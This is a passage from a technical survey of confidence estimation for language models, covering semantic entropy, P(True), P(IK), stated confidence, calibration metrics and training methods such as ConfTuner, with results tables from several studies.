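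Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations. They give the example of a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in some samples and wrongly in others. A model that has learned a falsehood from its training data will repeat it in all ten samples, and the entropy will be 0.

A more recent result is much lower. *BEACON*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, which is not much better than guessing. But *BEACON* also proposes a rival detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features and reaches 0.825 in its best run, and the comparison uses the preprint's own benchmark. The 0.595 is therefore weak evidence that semantic entropy has stopped working, though it is still a reason not to expect 0.79 on new models and new questions without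 checking.

### Is the frequency calibrated?

Two recent studies disagree about whether the probability of a model's answer is well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and measured how often each answer appeared, counting answers with the same meaning together. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining produces calibration when a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer, and that step-by-step reasoning makes this prediction hard.

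Müller and colleagues found that sampled answer frequency, which they call answer consistency, was well calibrated in exactly the conditions where Nakkiran and colleagues found calibration unreliable. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 open-weight models, all instruction-tuned or trained to reason. The average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled ten responses per prompt and applied answer consistency and three other confidence methods to the same responses. The other three methods were not well calibrated.

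The conflict may come partly from the measurements. Müller and colleagues summarised each method by correlating confidence with accuracy across bins. This shows whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not whether the two are equal. The correlation would be 1 even if accuracy were always half the confidence. They also inspected calibration plots, which would reveal such a gap, and judged them well aligned.

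The tasks also differ. For multiple choice, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each of the four options in a separate prompt, so a frequency of 0.9 means that nine of ten responses agreed on whether one option was correct. A model that rejected every option would be right three times out of four. Asking an open question and counting the answers is a very different task. The arithmetic problems had no options and gave similar results, so the multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain the result. For an instruction-tuned model, it seems reasonable to treat frequency as a promising score and check its calibration on the questions at hand.

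### Where likelihood works and how it fails

Answer likelihood works best when the whole answer is one token, such as an option letter or "yes" or "no", because wording then hardly matters. It works next best for short names, dates and numbers, provided the prompt keeps the model from adding words around them.

The probability of an answer fails as a measure of confidence first on long answers. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods that Müller and colleagues tested, is meant to remove the effect of wording at each token. It groups the likely alternatives by whether they agree with or contradict the token the model chose, then multiplies the results over the whole response. On long responses this product fell towards zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Plain likelihood is also a product over tokens, but without the correction for wording. A quick test is to plot the score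 against the number of tokens. If length predicts the score better than correctness does, the score mostly measures length.

When an answer can be phrased in many ways, a correct answer can get a low score. Someone with access to the weights can test for this by taking a few dozen answers known to be correct, rewording each one and computing the likelihood of every version. If the likelihoods differ greatly between versions of the same answer, the score can't be used with a fixed cut-off.

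A third failure is that the probabilities crowd near 1. When Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities of option letters, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not it was right. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed the same crowding, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models kept their probabilities more spread out. P(True) had the same problem because it also relies on token probabilities. Verbalized confidence also clustered on a few high values.

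ECE can hide this crowding, as it did for Signal A in the earlier example, so a histogram of the scores is worth drawing before computing anything. Crowded scores can still contain useful information. Signal B was crowded too, and its AUROC was 1. Müller and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing, as a general rule, that recalibration can't rescue crowded scores because the information is gone. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.99 look the same on a plot but may separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, and using logprobs rather than rounded probabilities preserves the difference. Computing AUROC on a few hundred graded answers will show whether a crowded score is worth recalibrating.

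## Having the model judge its own answer: P(True) and P(IK)

P(True), the self-evaluation score of Kadavath and colleagues, comes from a single token however long the answer is, so it avoids answer likelihood's dependence on wording. As with verbalized confidence, the model receives a question in words, but the program reads the reply as a token probability.

### How P(True) works

The program samples an answer from the model at temperature 1. It then builds a new prompt containing the original question, the sampled answer under the heading "Proposed Answer", and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The prompt stops where the model has to choose an option, and P(True) is the probability of A there.

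Lin and colleagues used a very similar signal in the same year and called it the indirect logit. One advantage they list is that it can handle questions with several correct answers. If someone asks for a river in France, "Seine" and "Loire" can both have a P(True) near 1, whereas their answer likelihoods cannot add up to more than 1.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), supplied missing words in passages (Lambada), did arithmetic, solved school-level maths word problems (GSM8K) and wrote short programs (HumanEval). The largest model was well calibrated when judging the ready-made options of multiple-choice questions, but its own answers were harder to judge. A random wrong option in a quiz may be absurd, while a wrong answer the model has just sampled is at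 least somewhat plausible by the model's own estimate. Comparisons between models support this explanation, since models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

Self-evaluation mostly improved with model size. Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this difference was smaller for smaller models. Brier scores don't show the trend on the hardest tasks, because the small models got almost every programming and maths problem wrong and so scored very well by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

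Model size is a less reliable guide to self-verification across model families. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-verification improved between Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was less reliable than its size would suggest. The comparison includes only a few models per family, so it can't establish a different relationship between size and reliability.

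### Examples and rival answers in the prompt

The prompt for P(True) can also include examples of proposed answers already marked true or false. Kadavath and colleagues compared a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples to one with 20 examples from the task being tested. With the fixed prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, nearly every answer scored above 0.5. The 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC, presumably because they show the model how often answers to this kind of question are right, which helps it set the general level of its scores. To get the same benefit, a user needs some graded answers to questions like their own.

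The other addition was a list of five answers sampled from the model, presented as "brainstormed ideas" before a question about whether one of them was correct. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The five ideas include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is right. The list shows the model alternative answers and gives it some information about how often it produces each one. Adding the list improved self-evaluation considerably on the short-answer tasks and less on programs and written maths solutions. Using both the list and 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

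A newer test found that showing a model rival answers improved P(True)'s ranking of right answers above wrong ones but made the model more overconfident. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each, and report detailed results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. On questions with one correct answer, adding candidate answers to the prompt raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.729 to 0.760. It also raised the average P(True) from 0.79 to 0.88, although only 48% of the answers were right.

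### Counting "True" when probabilities are hidden

Users of text-only interfaces can't see token probabilities, so they can only estimate P(True) by counting "True" replies. Tian and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, and the estimate had a higher ECE than sampled answer frequency on all three question sets. Wang, Ni and colleagues measured P(True) on the same model both from token probabilities and by counting replies, which shows how much worse the counted estimate is.

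| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Average confidence, one correct answer | Average confidence, six correct answers | AUROC, one correct answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), token probability | 0.792 | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| P(True), counted | 0.793 | 0.755 | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| P(True), token probability, candidates shown | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| P(True), counted, candidates shown | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
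| Sampled answer frequency | 0.513 | 0.359 | 0.802 | 0.753 |

The average confidence is almost the same either way because the share of "True" replies is an unbiased estimate of the probability. Counting replies lowers the AUROC, probably because many answers with a P(True) close to 1 end up with the same score. Showing candidates pushes the scores closer to 1, which should create more ties, and the AUROC loss from counting does grow, from 0.048 to 0.134. Someone who can see only the model's text should probably leave the candidates out.

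In the table, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 62% as the number of correct answers per question increased from one to six, but sampled answer frequency fell from 0.51 to 0.36 because the samples were spread over more correct answers. P(True) hardly changed, since it estimates whether one particular answer is correct. It was still worse than frequency at ranking answers, even on the mixed questions, where frequency has this disadvantage.

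### Normalizing "Yes" against "No"

A model doesn't have to put all its probability on the two replies the prompt offers. Some may go to "Correct", "The" or a line break. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10 for one answer, and both have 0.45 for another. The raw probability of "Yes" ranks the second answer higher, although the model favours "Yes" only for the first. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide by the total for the two replies:

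$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The first answer now scores 0.75 and the second 0.50. After the model has answered, the program makes one extra call that generates a single token. It asks whether the answer is correct, tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No", and reads the 20 most probable tokens. The program gives a reply missing from that list a probability of 0, so the score is exactly 1 if "No" is missing.

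Xie and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, they normalized the probability of the chosen label. For the other three (GSM8K, TriviaQA, and TriviaQA with retrieved documents), they had the model evaluate its own answer. On those three, AUROC ranged from 0.686 to 0.863 without solved examples in the prompt. Calibration varied more. The ECE was 0.026 for the larger Qwen3 model on GSM8K, where it answered 96% of the problems correctly, and 0.411 for the smaller Gemma model on TriviaQA, where it answered 53% correctly.

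Their results for normalization are more mixed than their description of it as consistently better than the raw probability. It made a large difference in three of the 15 combinations of model and self-evaluation task, such as raising AUROC from 0.516 to 0.819 for the smaller Gemma model on TriviaQA with documents. In the other 12, the change was between −0.003 and +0.019. One would expect this pattern if most of the models already put nearly all their probability on the two replies. Normalization is still a sensible default because it adds almost no computation.

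Having the model judge its own answer doesn't stop the scores from crowding at the ends of the scale. When Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3-4B's TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by score, the average score in each of the top six groups rounded to 1.000, but accuracy across those groups rose from 45% to 94%. The scores were useless as probabilities, but their order was still quite informative about which answers were correct.

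### Training the judgment

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which included correct and incorrect answers by the model, each labeled with the right verdict. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the verdict, raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.908 and cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.050. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct verdicts, gave an AUROC of 0.869 and an ECE of 0.191. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, gave an AUROC of 0.851 and an ECE of 0.172.

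The two training objectives explain much of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of some group of similar answers is correct, and the model replies "Yes" with probability $q$. If each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so whenever $a$ is above 0.5, the model earns most by always replying "Yes", even if $a$ is only 0.6. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy instead:

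$$-a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

The minimum is at $q = a$, where the model is calibrated. The TriviaQA results fit this closely. After GRPO, the average score was 0.01 in a group with 44% accuracy and 0.96 in the next group, with 67% accuracy. After supervised fine-tuning, the group averages rose gradually from 0.12 to 0.94 as accuracy rose from 5% to 98%.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the broader claim that GRPO and DPO damaged the model's confidence. Over all seven tasks, ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with DPO, while AUROC went from 0.806 to 0.809 with GRPO and to 0.785 with DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to the models' higher accuracy, which is plausible when most scores are close to 1. Qwen3-4B had also already been through GRPO at its developer, and the experiment can't show what that earlier round did.

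Better calibration made the score much easier to use with a threshold. Xie and colleagues had the system search for documents on a TriviaQA question only if the score was below a threshold. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same move raised it from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system searched for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for every question.

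### When the answer appears as the model's own

Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that their base models received no explicit signal of whether a proposed answer was their own or someone else's. Chat models get this signal from the chat template, the format that divides a conversation into turns and marks which text came from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether this label changes the model's confidence when the answer stays the same.

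The researchers placed each answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then measured the model's confidence by P(True), by a stated percentage and by a stated phrase such as "somewhat high". The main test used six open-weight chat models and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers inserted all four options in turn rather than letting the model choose, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have given.

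P(True) was on average 0.158 higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's, with differences ranging from 0.070 to 0.312 across models. Confidence stated as a percentage rose by 0.181, and confidence stated in phrases, converted to numbers, rose by 0.268. Since exactly one option is correct, the confidences for the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant. If the models had mainly been trying to please the user, they would have been more confident in the user's answers.

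The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, though less evenly. On GSM8K, moving the answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn raised the ECE of P(True) by 0.294 for Qwen3-4B but by only 0.004 for Gemma 3 27B. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, P(True) on MMLU rose by a smaller amount, 0.076.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it. On MMLU, this reduced the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190. The base versions of the same models averaged 0.096, so the change closed about half of the gap between the two versions. It closed the whole gap for Llama 3.1 70B.

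The turn label may not account for the whole effect on the stated percentages and phrases, because the wording changed along with the position. One prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Also, three quarters of the inserted MMLU answers were wrong, so anything that lowers inflated scores for right and wrong answers alike will improve both ECE and the Brier score, whether or not it separates the two any better. The recommendation is easy to try, but its effect on AUROC needs checking as well.

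This finding is separate from the earlier one that models have trouble judging their own samples. Kadavath and colleagues saw that trouble in models with no turn labels, so it must come from the content of the answers. Moving an answer into the user's message removes the label but doesn't change how plausible the content is to the model.

In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well, both at first and after a follow-up turn. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer, and barely changed when the user agreed with it or repeated the question. Asking a second time is therefore unlikely to yield a better P(True).

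### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(True) is the model's estimate that a particular answer is correct, whereas P(IK) predicts from the question alone whether the model will get it right. The model has to learn to predict P(IK) from labelled data. For each training question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained that question 30 times, labelled "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times.

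Kadavath and colleagues then added a value head, a small extra output that produces one number at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned it together with the whole model. They used a cross-entropy loss, which for this question is lowest when the head outputs 20/30, or 0.67, so the head learns to predict the share of correct samples even though each label is only a yes or a no. They also tried training the model to write its prediction as a percentage, but they saw no major gains on new tasks in early experiments and kept the value head.

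Despite its name, P(IK) measures the chance of a correct answer more than it measures knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example: a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three times in four. P(IK) also gives every answer to a question the same score. In the case above, the ten wrong samples and the 20 right ones would all get 0.67, whereas P(True) could in principle score the right ones higher. But P(IK) is available before the model starts writing, so a system could use it to send a hard question straight to a larger model.

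### How P(IK) transfers to new tasks

To see whether the prediction carries over to other kinds of question, Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA only and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python programming. They trained neither version on GSM8K.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
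|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

These AUROCs measure how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. They are not comparable with the AUROCs for P(True), which concern individual answers.

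After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its P(IK) values were inaccurate. The Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. On Lambada, P(IK) was uniformly too low, and the Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would give. P(IK) was mostly too low on new tasks, but on GSM8K, training on four tasks instead of one changed the model from underconfident to overconfident.

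One likely reason is that the head learns both which features make a question hard and how often the model succeeds on the training questions. Long numbers or obscure names may signal difficulty in many settings, so the head can still partly rank new questions by difficulty. But the success rate is specific to one task and prompt format, and the head can't infer from a new question how far to adjust it. A user who has graded answers from the new task can correct the overall level of the head's scores afterwards, but on Lambada the scores did little to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

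### Documents, hints and self-knowledge

P(IK) also rises when the prompt includes relevant source material, which the training questions never did. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

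Hints for GSM8K problems had a similar effect, with P(IK) rising as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model but produced lower scores than good hints. Hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK). A system that retrieves documents could therefore recompute P(IK) after the search to check whether the documents helped, as long as it allows for misleading ones.

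These results might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether a particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training data, using TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right, but by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

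They then trained each model to predict the other's success. For A's results, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's results, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. P(IK) thus seems to capture mostly how difficult a question is in general, at least between two models this similar. A developer who can't add a value head to a closed model could therefore grade its sampled answers and train an open model to predict the grades, probably with some loss of accuracy if the two models know different things.

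## Asking the model to state its confidence

Almost any chat model will give a confidence figure with its answer if asked, but getting an informative figure is harder. Some researchers have tried to improve the figures by training the model, and others by changing how they ask.

### Training GPT-3 to state a probability

Lin and colleagues used the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, which they split into sub-tasks by number of digits and format. For each sub-task used for training, they had GPT-3 answer 100 problems and labeled all 100 answers with its accuracy on that sub-task. If GPT-3 got 44% of a sub-task right, every answer in it received "Confidence: 44%", including the wrong ones. In a second version, the labels were five words, each covering a fifth of the scale.

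"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it on two other sets of questions. One set had harder problems in multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The questions with several right answers were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65% on them and 21% on the training problems. The paper compared the model's stated confidence with answer likelihood, which needed no training, and with a trained version of its "True" score, which works like P(True).

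| Signal | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated word | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
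| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated number did best on the first set and worst on the second. Answer likelihood is at a disadvantage when a question has several right answers, but the probability of "True" also did badly on the first set. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor result for "True" to overfitting.

Training GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead made its stated confidence much less well calibrated on the questions with several right answers (calibration error 0.407). GPT-3 had rarely got more than half of a training sub-task right, so it had seen few labels above 50%, and Lin and colleagues suspect that it could only write numbers it had seen in training. A model trained this way seems to learn a general level of confidence as well as the differences between questions, as the P(IK) models did.

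### A loss for confidence tokens

Labels based on group accuracy treat every problem in a group alike. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid them with a training method that only needs to know whether each answer was right. The model writes its answer and then "Confidence:", and the program reads the probability $q_i$ of each number token $i$ from 0 to $N$, rescaled so that they add up to 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

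$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \Bigl(y - \frac{i}{N}\Bigr)^2$$

The loss is the average Brier score of the numbers the model could state, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586. In this case, training lowers the loss by moving probability towards smaller numbers.

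When the chance of a right answer is $\eta$, the expected loss works out as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \Bigl(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\Bigr)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The model can't change the second term. The first term is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to $\eta$, so a model that is right two times out of three does best by writing 67%. The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule for written numbers. In Xie and colleagues' "Yes" or "No" test, putting all the probability on one reply left the score with no middle values. Here the reply is itself a number, so it can still take middle values, with only a rounding error.

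Li and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, with one answer per question. HotpotQA questions usually take several steps of reasoning. Training took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The figures below are averages over four question sets not used in training (GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA).

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
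|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

The rise in AUROC is the more interesting result. The scoring rule alone doesn't explain it, since Wang, Luo and colleagues trained with a similar penalty and improved only ECE.

The gains were uneven. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at about 0.51. Training Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231, so calibration still depends heavily on the choice of training questions. Llama's accuracy also fell, from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA and from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA.

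Developers can't apply this loss to a closed model, but they can train an open one to judge the closed model's answers. Li and colleagues had their trained Llama state its confidence in answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Averaged over all five question sets, its ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.595. They also report that the trained Llama's stated confidence beat P(True) from the original Llama, which hadn't had this training.

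### Ways of asking

Most users can't train the model and have to rely on the prompt. A simple one might read:

> Answer the question in as few words as you can. On a new line, write "Confidence:" and a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely your answer is to be right. Write 50 if it is as likely to be wrong as right. Do not add an explanation.

The program reads the number and divides it by 100. Every part of this prompt could be different.

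The prompt could ask for a phrase instead of a number. Phrases are easier for human readers, but someone has to assign a probability to "fairly likely" before computing ECE. AUROC requires only the order of the phrases. When Li and colleagues asked their models for "high", "medium" or "low", the models trained on percentages still ranked answers better than the untrained ones. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.651 with training and 0.572 without. They also asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert those words into a percentage. The ranking was as good as with stated numbers (0.682 against 0.674), but ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.148.

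The order of answer and confidence matters too. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before any reasoning or answer estimates whether the model will solve the problem, much as P(IK) does, while confidence stated afterwards estimates whether a particular answer is right. The trained Llama did better when it answered first, with an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.643 when it stated its confidence first.

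A second option is to ask for the confidence in a separate turn or a new conversation. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a version for reasoning models, in which the model is given its reasoning and answer in a new turn and chooses one of ten confidence classes. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) omits the answering step, on the hypothesis that working out an answer interferes with judging one's chances of getting it right. Its prompt lists ten questions and asks how many the model could answer correctly. The result is one number for all ten questions, so it can't be used to identify which answer to distrust.

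The prompt can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each, a format Tian and colleagues introduced. Having to name alternatives should make the model less likely to assign 95% to its first guess.

Small changes in the prompt's wording affect large models less than small ones. Xia and colleagues varied the scale and replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and the larger models' stated confidence varied less across the versions.

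### How far prompting gets

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early test of these choices in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight question sets, covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, object counting, law and business ethics. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. Average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627, so even the best model was not much better than chance at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

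They then tried four other ways of prompting the model. In the first, they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In the second, they asked for a confidence in each step and multiplied the confidences together. In the third, called self-probing, they showed the model its answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. In the fourth, they asked for several guesses. No method was best in every case, but self-probing improved GPT-4's results most consistently, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" or "a confident GPT" made almost no difference.

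Some of the apparent gains in calibration came from better answers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28% to 80% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in identifying the wrong answers.

The opposite can happen when the prompt asks for several guesses. GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K was still fairly low, at 0.196, but the model got only 23% of the problems right, presumably because it was guessing without working them out. A prompt that improves the confidence figures but lowers accuracy this much is no use to someone who needs the answers. Using one prompt to get the answer and another to get the confidence avoids the problem.

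Asking the same question repeatedly helped more than rewording the request. Xiong and colleagues collected five answers from GPT-3.5 in three ways: sending the same prompt five times, paraphrasing the question, and adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a random answer. They measured confidence as the share of responses that agreed with the original answer.

| GPT-3.5, average over five question sets | Responses | ECE | AUROC |
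|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, step-by-step prompt | 1 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated confidence, several guesses | 1 | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement, same prompt | 5 | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Agreement, paraphrased questions | 5 | 0.243 | 0.692 |
| Agreement, misleading hints | 5 | 0.173 | 0.696 |

Much of the advantage came from GSM8K, where sending the same prompt five times gave an AUROC of 0.927. The AUROC on the law questions was 0.656, so repeating the prompt helps less when a model lacks specialist knowledge.

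Repeated answers and stated numbers can also work together. One of the combinations Xiong and colleagues tested weights each response by its stated confidence $C_i$. For a proposed answer $\tilde{Y}$ and sampled answers $\hat{Y}_i$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y})\, C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Suppose three of five responses give "12", with confidences of 90, 80 and 100, and two give "15", with confidences of 60 and 70. The score for "12" is 0.60 if every response counts equally, and 270/400, or 0.675, if each response is weighted by its confidence.

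Another combination method, Pair-Rank, uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses and ignores the stated numbers. It assumes that guess $u$ comes before guess $v$ with probability $P_u/(P_u+P_v)$ and looks for the probabilities $P$ that best explain the orders in all the responses.

With GPT-4 on six question sets, Pair-Rank had the best calibration, with an average ECE of 0.069 compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. Xiong and colleagues recommend the average weighted by stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong ones, because it had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets. The case for it is weaker than that count suggests, because its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.41, which is worse than chance. Across all six sets its AUROC averaged 0.669, the same as plain agreement and below Pair-Rank's 0.676.

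Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with scores from token probabilities, but only on GPT-3. The AUROC was 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for token probabilities. They call this gap narrow, but since 0.5 is chance, it would be fairer to say that token probabilities contained a little information and the stated numbers hardly any. Calibration depended heavily on the prompt. On GSM8K, the product of the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.077 when GPT-3 got 12% of the problems right, and 0.523 when step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 52%. The second ECE equals the accuracy, so the product must have been close to 0 for nearly every answer. It looked well calibrated with the first prompt only because so few answers were right.

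### Does the scale matter?

Newer models still favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, school maths and questions that invite common misconceptions. The three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95 and was right on 85% of the questions where it did.

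Still, the ranking was much better than in 2023, with AUROC ranging from 0.74 for a small Qwen3 model to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Xiong and colleagues used different questions, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress exactly. But stated confidence can evidently help separate correct answers from incorrect ones even when a model uses only a handful of round numbers.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. To compare scales, they converted every figure to the range from 0 to 1, called anything above a cut-off "high confidence", and calculated

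$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence, $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones get high confidence, the result is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. A signal with no information scores 0. They also divided this result by a reference value for the task to adjust for difficulty, so the ideal ratio is 1.

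A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest ratio for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It raised the ratio by 0.03 to 0.08 compared with a scale from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95. The gain stayed the same for the two models retested at higher temperatures, and for GPT-5.2 under two other wordings of the prompt.

The cut-offs Dai and Wang used, 0.9 and 0.95, may explain part of this. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a reply of 10 is above 0.9, while on a scale from 0 to 20 both 19 and 20 are. Changing the scale therefore changes which replies count as confident. AUROC would be a cleaner test because it doesn't need a cut-off. Using the 0 to 20 scale takes no extra work, but it is unlikely to make a poor signal good.

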